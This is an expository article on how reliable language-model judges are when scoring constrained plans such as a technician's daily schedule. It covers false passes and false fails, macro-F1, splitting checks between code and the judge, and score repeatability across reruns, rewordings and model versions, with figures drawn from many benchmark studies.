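The code always returns the same score for the same verdicts and raw quality. A judge that has to apply the rule itself may forget it or get the arithmetic wrong. The HYVE prompt, for example, tells GPT-4.1 both to check the schema and to apply the cap of 2, though one line of code could enforce the cap. If the judge noticed a schema error but still gave the answer a 4, a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the score alone.

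The rule can be even vaguer. For comparison with TripScore, Qu and colleagues wrote a prompt for an ordinary judge that scores itineraries from 0 to 100. They instruct the judge to deduct points for broken hard constraints first, but don't specify how many. The anchors are 30–45 for plans with significant flaws, such as time conflicts, and 70–85 for plans with minor flaws that don't disrupt the trip. P2 could fall into either range, depending on how serious the judge considers 15 missing minutes. The comparison with travel experts used only valid plans, so it doesn't show how judges handled this choice.

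Keeping the rule in code also makes it easy to change. A developer who replaces the cap with a gate can recalculate every old score from the stored verdicts without calling the judge again. The same verdicts can produce a gated score for the dispatcher and a graded one for training. The judge's prompt doesn't need to mention the consequences of a failure, and leaving them out may help, because a judge told that one "no" will reduce a good plan's score to 0 might be less likely to answer "no".

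Code cannot correct a wrong verdict, though, and strict rules increase the effect of some mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails P1 on one constraint, P1 loses 10 points under the additive penalty and all 85 under the gate. The chance of at least one such mistake also grows with the number of constraints. Suppose a judge checks ten hard constraints and wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently of the others. A gate would then give about 18% of valid plans a score of 0. This is a strong reason to let validators supply as many verdicts as possible.

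Changing the scoring rule doesn't correct for a fault that the judge misses. If the judge overlooks the short drive in P2, the code counts no broken constraints, and P2 scores 100 under all four rules.

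## How well do language models detect broken constraints?

A judge that checks hard constraints can make a *false pass*, where it marks a broken constraint as satisfied, or a *false fail*, where it marks a satisfied constraint as broken. With a false pass on P2's short drive, the technician arrives late at B. With a false fail on P1, the dispatcher loses a good plan. The two error rates can differ widely, and overall accuracy doesn't show either one.

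### GPT-4 as a plan checker

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 both write and check plans for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks into a required arrangement. Whenever GPT-4 rejected a plan, it described the fault and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. VAL, a validator that always gives the right verdict on such plans, then checked the 100 final plans. GPT-4 had passed 38 of the 45 invalid plans and 54 of the 55 valid ones.

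The experiment's design inflates that 84% false-pass rate. GPT-4 replaced the plans it rejected, so the invalid plans it caught usually dropped out of the count, while those it missed stayed in. It was also checking its own plans, which can make a judge more lenient. Still, its checks were much less useful than VAL's. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems in a single attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when VAL checked them.

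Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, then measured GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of proposed solutions.

| Problem | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) |
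| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) |

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with unrelated names for the actions, such as "succumb". Graph colouring requires connected points to have different colours and is closely related to scheduling. The Game of 24 is an arithmetic puzzle. Stechly and colleagues also give an accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld, which implies 53 more errors than the table shows, so the table's two rates for Blocksworld may be too low.

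GPT-4 was lenient in the 2023 experiment, but here it rejected nearly every plan once the actions had strange names. Its accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

### Newer models

Newer models are far better at this kind of problem. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had two models classify plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, as valid or invalid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time, and GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o accepted about 3% of the invalid plans and rejected 32% of the valid ones, and that both rates were below 1% for GPT-5.

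This result greatly weakens the case made by the GPT-4 studies, at least for plans whose only rules concern what must be true before each action. PlanBench has been public since 2023, so GPT-5 may have seen some of its problems in training. The task is also more like finding P3's fault, a misplaced step, than finding P2's, which requires subtraction. There are no comparable figures for schedules with clock times, or for the strongest models of late 2026. Scheduling benchmarks tend to validate schedules with code, so they don't measure how well models can do it. Sharma and Sharma, for example, use an optimization solver for SCHEDBench.

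Evidence from software suggests that models still overlook faults that appear only in unusual cases. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models had to decide whether programs had certain properties, such as being free of a particular kind of bug. They made 1,069 false passes and 148 false fails. These are raw counts, so the ratio of about seven to one depends partly on how many of the programs had faults. Missed edge cases were the most common cause of false passes, accounting for 44% of them. A similar edge case in a schedule might be a visit that runs past midnight.

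### How high accuracy can hide false passes

Suppose a judge checks ten hard constraints in each of 100 schedules. Sixty are valid, and the other 40 break one constraint each.

| | Judge marks as satisfied | Judge marks as broken |
|---|---|---|
| 960 satisfied constraints | 950 | 10 |
| 40 broken constraints | 24 | 16 |

The judge is right 966 times out of 1,000 (96.6%), but it misses 24 of the 40 faults. A judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would be right 96% of the time. If the ten false fails are in ten different valid schedules, a gate that uses this judge lets through 50 valid schedules and 24 invalid ones, so nearly a third of the schedules the dispatcher sends out are impossible to follow.

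The proportions in this example are plausible. In *PlanningBench* (2026), plans from GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting passed 92% of their checks on average, but only 63% of the plans passed every check. As planners improve, broken constraints become rarer, and a judge's accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether it finds them.

The F1 score deals with this by looking at one label at a time. For the label "broken", *precision* is the share of "broken" verdicts that are right, here 16 out of 26, and *recall* is the share of broken constraints that the judge finds, here 16 out of 40. F1 combines the two:

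F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge's F1 is 0.48 for broken constraints and 0.98 for satisfied ones. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores, 0.73 here, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The judge that marks everything as satisfied has a macro-F1 of 0.49.

### Constraints in written instructions

The same problem appears in real data. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) contains 141 instructions with 653 constraints, and a response to each instruction from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Human annotators labelled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as not met, so always answering "met" would give an accuracy of 0.850. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, reached 0.858. Only three of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting exceeded 0.850, and one of those used Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough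 to run on modest hardware.

Macro-F1 separates the judges more clearly. Always answering "met" would score 0.31, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.529 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.598. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.637, but its accuracy was only 0.828, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have passed over the judge with the most balanced results.

The scores are low partly because most judges marked partly met constraints as met more often than as partly met. There were only 33 of these constraints, and Lee, Koh and colleagues acknowledge that people can also find the boundary hard to draw. Hard constraints don't need a "partly met" label. P2 allows half of the driving time it needs, and a judge offered that label might choose it even though nobody could make the drive in that time. For hard constraints, the prompt should define anything short of full compliance as a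 failure.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used only two labels, met and not met, for the constraints in 6,011 responses to 842 instructions. About three-quarters of the constraints were met. This table gives the F1 scores for some of the judges and for a separate group of people who did the same task.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
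| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 |

The judges' F1 scores differ by at most 0.06 on constraints that responses met, but by 0.40 on constraints that responses broke. F1 tends to be lower for a rarer label, and even people scored only 0.744, so part of the difficulty comes from the constraints themselves. The best judge came fairly close to the human score. The judges were also worse at ranking responses from stronger models, probably because those responses had fewer and subtler faults.

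Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, which code could often check instead. They did worst on constraints about style and situation, which depend on an understanding of social context. These constraints also showed the largest gap between judges and people.

### Rearranging the prompt

Lee, Koh and colleagues also tested whether rearranging the judging prompt without changing its content affected the verdicts. They reversed or shuffled the list of constraints, changed its formatting, or moved sections of the prompt. The results combine all three changes, so they don't isolate the effect of constraint order.

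These changes altered 2.9% of verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning and 9.0% from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Random variation probably doesn't explain all of the altered verdicts. Two runs of an unchanged prompt gave different verdicts on only 2.6% of constraints for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5% for GPT-5.2, even though those runs used a setting that makes answers more random.

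Rewording or reorganising the response, without changing which constraints it met, altered between 3.6% and 7.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, exactly half of the changes that affected correctness turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the other half corrected a wrong one.

### Plans made of tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on something closer to a constrained plan. Each of its 3,808 workflows has a business request, a list of 8 to 19 software tools, and a reference sequence of two to five tool calls that fulfils the request. One request asks whether a purchase looks unusual given the customer's normal spending. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions. The hard version is vaguer but needs the same calls.

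Five models planned the calls, and six judges scored the plans, with and without the reference sequence. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Code compared each plan with the reference and gave four scores from 0 to 1:

- tool choice, which falls for each missing or extra tool;
- argument structure, which depends on the names of the inputs to each call but not their values;
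- sequence, the share of positions where the plan calls the same tool as the reference;
- coverage, the share of the required tools that the plan uses.

The judges scored the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1. Verma and colleagues report how closely the judges' scores matched the code's, with 100% for identical scores. If the code gives 0.67 and the judge gives 1, the match is 67%.

Verma and colleagues say that all six judges, whatever their size, converge on a match of 77–82% on hard requests without a reference. Results for individual planners ranged more widely, from 69% to 85%, but each judge averaged between 78% and 80% across the five planners. Combining the six judges gave 79.5%, no better than the best one alone, so the judges seem to make many of the same mistakes.

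These numbers are less impressive than they look because Verma and colleagues told the judges to give full marks unless they found a clear violation. If a judge always gave full marks, its agreement with the code would equal the code's average score, so that score is a useful baseline.

| Planner | Always giving full marks | The six judges |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
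| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |

The judges improved on the baseline by 5 to 8 points for GPT-5.4's plans, but by almost nothing for Llama-3.3-70B's. Changing the default from full marks to half marks raised the average match by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by at most 1 point for the other three planners. The full-marks default therefore explains some of the faults the judges missed in weak planners' plans, but not the small gains over the baseline for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

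### Argument structure and sequence

Argument structure is the closest of the four scores to schema compliance. Judges without a reference had 88–90% agreement with the code, averaged over all levels of difficulty, but the code's average score for argument structure was 90.5%, so a judge that always gave full marks would have done about as well. The code is also stricter than a schema because it takes off half a mark for a call with extra inputs, even if the tool accepts them. A human reviewer disagreed with the code's score for 21 of 120 plans, mostly for this reason.

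Sequence is the criterion closest to time ordering, and the match was lower, at 79–81%. Some of the mismatch arose because the code scored too strictly. In the request about the unusual purchase, one call checks the time of the purchase, another checks the amount, and a third combines the results. Llama-3.3-70B swapped the first two calls, which doesn't change the outcome, but the code gave it only 0.33 for sequence, while QwQ-32B gave it full marks.

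In the technician's schedule, this scoring method can rank an invalid plan above a valid one. Visiting C at 09:00, A at 10:30 and B at 12:00 is valid, because the only rule about order is that A comes before B. If P1 were the reference, this plan would match it at no position and score 0. The invalid P3, with the order B, A, C, would match at the last position and score 0.33. A check on order should test only the pairs whose order matters, which here means A and B.

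These results also leave out much of what can go wrong in a schedule. Verma and colleagues told the judges to ignore input values, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would notice a start time of 10:15 that should have been 10:30.

### What helps a judge find faults

More detailed instructions sometimes help. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B's plans, a structured rubric that defined each of the four scores raised the match by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a loosely worded prompt. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B's plans, the rubric raised the match by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Both judges had the reference sequence.

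A reference solution can help or mislead a judge. It raised the average match for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect was largest for sequence, where the match ranged from 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86% for GPT-OSS-20B when judges had a reference.

In one case, a plan to check a cloud-computing budget began with a call that needed a predicted trend, which nothing had yet calculated. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected this error without the reference. With the reference, it gave the plan full marks for sequence, wrongly treating the two calls as independent. When Verma and colleagues substituted a reference from an unrelated request, Gemini's agreement with the code hardly changed, which suggests that it was not making good use of the correct reference.

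Reasoning improved judging on two benchmarks but made little difference on a third. On AgentJudgeBench, turning reasoning off changed QwQ-32B's match by no more than 0.3 points in any comparison. On MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.051 for all four models that could run with or without it. On IF-RewardBench, turning it off lowered the correlation between GLM-4.6's ranking of responses and the human ranking from 0.42 to 0.28. Reasoning may have made little difference to QwQ-32B because its task was mostly to compare names and had a lenient default. A judge that has to work out whether there are 30 minutes between two visits has more to gain from reasoning.

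Specialised training does not guarantee better judging. Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade text, scored 20 to 30 points below the six general models on AgentJudgeBench. On IF-RewardBench, strong general models also ranked responses much better than models built to provide training rewards.

### Dividing the work between code and the judge

The best way to reduce false passes is to give the judge fewer constraints to check. This table divides up the technician's requirements, including a quiet place to have lunch.

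| Requirement | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|
| The plan parses and has the right fields, types and values | Code |
| Visits are long enough, trips have 30 minutes and parking costs add up | Code |
| A comes before B, and no visits overlap | Code |
| The lunch venue is on the supplied list | Code |
| The lunch venue is quiet, according to its description | Judge |
| The visit to B avoids the baby's nap | A person finds out the times, then code compares them |

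An ordinary sequence of actions is simple to check. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that every line is a recognised action, that each action is possible after the ones before it, and that the final state meets the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) recommends using validators to block impossible actions, the most common failure among the four models it covers.

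The share of constraints that code can check depends on the task. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), only 104 of 234 hard constraints on written proposals, or 44%, included a number that code could test. The share should be higher for schedules in JSON, where code can read even the order of visits.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two approaches on 120 finished computer tasks. Code that inspected the state of the software matched human judgments on 97.3% of individual checks, and a judge that worked from screenshots matched them on 92.2%. The gap was wider for whole tasks, where the code matched on 113 and the judge on 95, because one wrong check can change the overall verdict. The code had better information, so the comparison doesn't show how well a judge with the same data would have done.

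The judge checks the semantic requirements because code cannot, not because judges are especially good at it. If breaking one of these requirements would do serious harm, a person should review the plan even when the judge passes it. Known error rates can help correct the pass rate for a whole batch, but they don't identify which plans the judge got wrong.

### When a model writes the checks

Someone still has to turn the rules into code, and a language model can make errors doing so. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which models translated problems into PDDL, the standard language for planning software. Most of the translations had valid syntax, but only 25–34% had the right meaning.

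Ramani and colleagues found that translating plans into a formal model could be less reliable than judging them directly. GPT-5 translated each problem and plan, and a separate program checked the resulting model. About 7% of the results were unusable, and the verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans itself. Most of the errors were valid plans marked as failing, but some translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's meaning.

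That experiment required a new translation for every plan. The technician's plans are already in JSON and the rules are the same each day, so a developer can have a model write the checks once and then review them. Sharma and Sharma avoid the problem by starting from formal scheduling data and writing the English version from it. Two experts compared 100 of the English problems with the originals and found no errors in meaning.

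Reviewing checks matters because a faulty check makes the same mistake on every plan it affects. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, gives two examples of faulty checks written by a model. One required a Markdown response to have a heading, a list and emphasised text, when any one of them should have been enough. The other was meant to test only whether a response was in JSON, but it also tested the word count, so a response of the wrong length would have failed twice.

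A judge can help find such mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined a sample of responses that had narrowly failed a coded check, and the researchers reviewed its objections by hand. They found that when a response quoted its instructions, the code could mistake the quotation for the answer, which affected at least 7,581 results. The sample contained only failures, so this method would not have found responses that the code had wrongly passed.

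Plans with known faults can reveal mistakes in the checks a model writes. P1 should pass every check, P2 should fail only the travel check, and P3 should fail only the order check. If P3 passes, the rule that A comes before B is missing or wrong. If P3 also fails the check on A's start time, the model has probably written "before 11:00" instead of "11:00 or earlier".

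## Does the same plan get the same score twice?

Suppose a judge gives P1 an 88 on Monday and an 80 on Tuesday. The judge may have answered the same prompt differently, the planner may have reworded or reformatted the plan without changing any visit times, or the provider may have replaced the judge model with a newer version. *Repeatability*, how closely a judge's scores agree when it scores the same plan again, covers only the first of these, but a dispatcher with a cut-off of 85 needs to know about all three.

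### Measuring the change

*Score variance* is the average squared distance between a plan's scores and their mean. If a judge gives P1 80, 85, 85, 85 and 90, the mean is 85 and the variance is (25 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 25) / 5 = 10. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3 points.

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement after allowing for luck:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

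An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. The correction for chance matters most when one verdict is very common. If a judge accepts 95% of plans in each of two runs, the verdicts would match on 90.5% of plans by chance. If this judge's verdicts match on 90% of plans, its alpha is slightly below 0.

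The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. In its simplest form:

ICC = variance between plans / (variance between plans + variance between repeated scores)

The ICC depends on the plans as well as the judge. Suppose repeated scores of the same plan have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the plans range from terrible to excellent, with a standard deviation of 20, the ICC is 400 / 436, or 0.92. If they are all fairly good, with a standard deviation of 5, the ICC is 25 / 61, or 0.41, although the judge is just as noisy.

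### Asking again

In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-OSS-120B marked 9,045 answers from each of three models, and it marked each answer five times. It gave 86–90% of the answers the same mark every time. Changes in the other marks nearly cancelled out, so no model's average moved by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who compares planners over thousands of plans can mostly ignore this kind of noise, but it could change the score a dispatcher relies on when deciding on a single plan.

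Some judges' verdicts vary much more between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran each of three open models three times on two tasks. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, alpha was 0.27 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. When the models judged whether a single summary was consistent with its source, which is closer to checking a hard constraint, alpha was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 respectively.

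*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two judges score and compare pairs of answers, and repeated every score and every comparison 50 times. The judges gave the answers in a pair nearly equal scores but still picked winners. Individual scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the 10-point scale, more than the average gap between the two answers. In the direct comparisons, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question, and on one question the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs. Some of this disagreement may be position bias, because the study shuffled the order of the answers.

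The ICC for single scores in that study was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both figures would probably be higher for a more varied set of answers, since the scores in this set averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on constrained plans. Language models planned asteroid-mining missions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the plans against 26 yes/no criteria written by experts. When Gemini scored 20 plans five times each, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single score was 0.75. With only 20 plans, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.87.

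### Rewording the plan

A good judge should also give the same score to two versions of a plan that differ only in wording. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, from May 2026, tested this with travel plans for groups. The researchers adapted each of five real requests for two, three, five and eight travellers. They then wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan for each adapted request, which made 60 plans.

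They then reworded each plan in 55 ways, using code for some versions and a language model for others. The rewordings kept the places, times and prices, and satisfied the same constraints. Some changed only the headings or spacing. Others discussed the travellers in a different order, or described the effect of a compromise before its cause. The study assumes that a person would give all versions of a plan the same score.

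Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored every version once, and the original text five more times, on a scale from 1 to 10. All three ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next token. This table gives the average variance for the good and medium plans.

| Travellers | Same text repeated | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
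| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 |

With eight travellers, the variance across rewordings was 2.6 times the variance across repetitions. On a 0–100 scale, the standard deviations were about 12 points across rewordings and 7 points across repetitions.

The ratio of 2.6 should be read with care because each rewording got only one score, so the 1.10 includes ordinary repetition noise. The wording itself added only about 0.7. Gemini also gave identical text the same score every time, which lowered the average for repetition and raised the ratio. For the other two judges, the ratio was about 1.5. The ratio did not depend on having a large group, since it was 2.7 with two travellers.

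Individual shifts could be large. In a plan for a photographer, a traveller with limited mobility and a traveller with little time, changing the order in which the plan discussed the three people moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5 (28 to 50 on a 0–100 scale). DeepSeek's scores for five different orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 (28 to 81), although some of that range was probably repetition noise.

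The study attributes the instability mainly to how a plan presents the travellers and the compromises between them, but its figures suggest that scores are also sensitive to wording and formatting. With eight travellers, ordinary paraphrasing produced a variance of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 from reordering the travellers. Changing only spacing, bullets and emphasis produced a variance of 0.52, compared with 0.34 when the text was repeated unchanged.

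The technician's plans are in JSON, which limits this problem. Code can also put every plan into the same layout and remove any commentary before the judge reads it.

### Four ways to score a group plan

The same study tested, on Gemini only, whether a more structured method would make scores steadier. Gemini's scores never changed on repetition, so all the variance came from the rewording.

| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers |
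|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Fixed rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Per person, weights chosen by the judge | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Per person, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The fixed rubric has five dimensions, such as constraint satisfaction and fairness, and code combines their scores with set weights. The checklist has yes/no questions, including three for each traveller. In per-person scoring, the judge rates how well the plan suits each traveller and decides how much each traveller should count. The last row uses the same ratings but counts everyone equally.

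An overall score was the steadiest method for two travellers but among the least steady for eight. The checklist was the least steady for every group except the one with five travellers, which is surprising because yes/no questions seem to leave less room for interpretation. A long checklist doesn't guarantee a steady score either. With eight travellers, the checklist had at least 24 questions. If rewording changed the answers independently, the changes would partly cancel out and the variance would be at most about 0.84. It was actually 2.22, so many of the answers must have changed together.

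### Why weights chosen during scoring add noise

Suppose a plan gives the technician a perfect lunch break but a very late finish, so that it earns 100 for lunch and 0 for the finish. If the judge gives lunch 60% of the weight, the plan scores 60. If it gives lunch 50% the next time, the plan scores 50, although the judge's opinion of lunch and the finish hasn't changed. P1 earns 100 on both preferences, so it scores 100 with any weights. In general, the shift in the score is:

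shift = (w₁ − m₁)s₁ + (w₂ − m₂)s₂ + … + (wₙ − mₙ)sₙ

Here s is the score for a preference or person, w is the weight the judge gives it this time, and m is the judge's average weight for it. The weights always add up to 1, so changes in the weights cancel out if all the scores are equal. These changes matter most when a plan suits some people well and others badly.

In one plan for five travellers, the judge rated their satisfaction at 8, 8, 6, 2 and 1. For one rewording, it gave the two least satisfied travellers more weight than usual, which lowered the plan's score from about 4.4 to 3.7, or by 8 points on a 0–100 scale.

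However, changes in the weights explained only 2–7% of the variance in the per-person scores. Most of the noise came from the satisfaction ratings. Equal weights lowered the variance for eight travellers from 0.96 to 0.72, but part of that drop may have come from averaging out rating errors more evenly.

The proposed solution, DecompR, sets the weights from the request before the judge sees any plan, giving more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to meet. For eight travellers, one version had a variance of 0.75, nearly as low as with equal weights. When the different methods were used as rewards to train planners, the planner trained with DecompR scored 7.07 for group satisfaction on held-out tasks, compared with 6.50 for overall scoring and 6.31 for the fixed rubric. The fixed rubric was about as steady as DecompR but led to a weaker result, so a steady score isn't necessarily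 useful.

### A different judge

Changing the judge can move scores more than repeating a call does. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, each of 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. Differences between the essays accounted for 60% of the variance, differences in the judges' overall strictness for 17%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14%, and repetition for 8%. On a 0–100 scale, the most lenient judge averaged 3 points above the human scores and the strictest 19 points below.

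A new version of the same model can give different scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 13 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 12.5 points higher than Nova Lite. A dispatcher who changed versions without noticing might conclude that the planner had become worse or better.

Scoring a fixed set of plans with both versions will usually reveal such a shift. In the essay study, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four version changes. The fifth, a 2-point shift between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, needed about 100 essays. Storing the old scores lets the developer make this comparison even if the provider withdraws the old model, as happened with one of the judges during that study.

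Judges can also disagree about which planner is best. del Campo and colleagues had four models use a rubric of yes/no criteria to score ten mission plans from each of the same four models. GPT-5's plans averaged 10.8 out of 26 when GPT-5 was the judge and 19.8 when Gemini 3 Pro was. Both Gemini judges ranked o3's plans first, while o3 and GPT-5 ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's first, although del Campo and colleagues describe the planners' relative performance as stable.

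None of these repeatability studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### What temperature 0 can hide

Developers often set the temperature to 0 so that a judge will repeat its answers. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 51% to a score of 85 and 49% to a score of 75. At temperature 0 it will always return 85, which looks reliable. But adding a heading to the plan might reverse the two probabilities and lower the score by 10 points. At a higher temperature, repeated calls would return both scores and reveal the judge's uncertainty.

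In the group-travel study, Gemini-3-Flash's scores did not vary when the same judgement was repeated. But for good and medium plans with eight travellers, its scores varied more across rewordings than those of either other judge.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's repeated scores for the same group of plans had a variance of about 0.9. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One possible cause is small rounding differences that arise when a provider processes many requests together.

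A higher temperature does not always make a judge's average score less useful. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its scores for a response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between its average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. The true levels were far apart, which made the responses easy to rank.

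Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy without sampling was at most 0.7 percentage points below the average for a single run with sampling. The evidence for combining runs is better. For Qwen3-32B, the majority verdict of three runs was 80.6% accurate on the summaries, compared with 79.4% for one run.

A judge that repeats its verdicts can still be wrong in a consistent direction. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairwise comparisons at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a repeat reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. However, Gemini chose the answer in one position in the prompt in about 63% of its comparisons, and Qwen did so in about 69%.

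### What averaging can and cannot correct

If a judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k independent scores has a standard deviation of:

σ / √k

Averaging four scores therefore halves the random error, and halving it again takes 16 scores. Averaging does not reduce *bias*, the part of the error that is the same every time.

Suppose experts would give a plan 70, but the judge's scores average 80, with a standard deviation of 6. The judge's bias is then 10 points. The "typical error" below combines this bias with the random error that remains after averaging k scores: √(10² + 6²/k).

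| Scores averaged | Random error | Range of 95% of averages | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 68–92 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 74–86 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 77–83 | 10.1 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 78.5–81.5 | 10.0 |

The average gets closer to 80, so after 64 calls the dispatcher has a very precise number that is still 10 points too high.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges using a 0–100 rubric with score anchors. Llama-3-8B gave an answer the same score three times in a row 97% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 92% of the time. But on average, Llama's scores were 23 points above the human ratings and Qwen's were 9.5 points above.

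A bias that raises every plan's score equally doesn't affect the choice between plans, but random error does. If that error has a standard deviation of 6 points, the gap between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 8.5, so an 88 and an 82 could easily belong to equally good plans. The dispatcher would need to average about a dozen scores per plan to tell apart two plans whose true scores differ by 5 points.

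Averaging also raises the ICC, according to this formula, where r is the ICC of a single score:

ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the mission plans, r was 0.748, so the average of five scores should have a reliability of 3.74 / 3.992, or 0.937, which matches the figure del Campo and colleagues report. This shows that the average is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

Averaging repeated scores only reduces errors that vary between the repeats. If the wording of the text causes an error, sending the same text again won't average it out, so the developer would have to average scores for several rewordings. Similarly, averaging scores from different judges can reduce the effect of one strict model, but it won't remove a mistake that they all make.

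### Which verdicts deserve a second look?

An average repeatability figure doesn't tell a dispatcher whether to trust today's score for P1. In October 2026, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, proposed a way to estimate the risk that a panel of judges has made a mistake on a particular item. Most of their tests involve choosing between two answers. The method uses three warning signs:

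- the panel as a whole has no clear preference (U);
- individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers would predict (C);
- the judges' preferences change when the answers swap places or the rubric is reworded (S).

Each sign becomes a percentile from 0 to 1, based on how the item compares with others, and the formula combines them:

risk = 1 − ∛((1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S))

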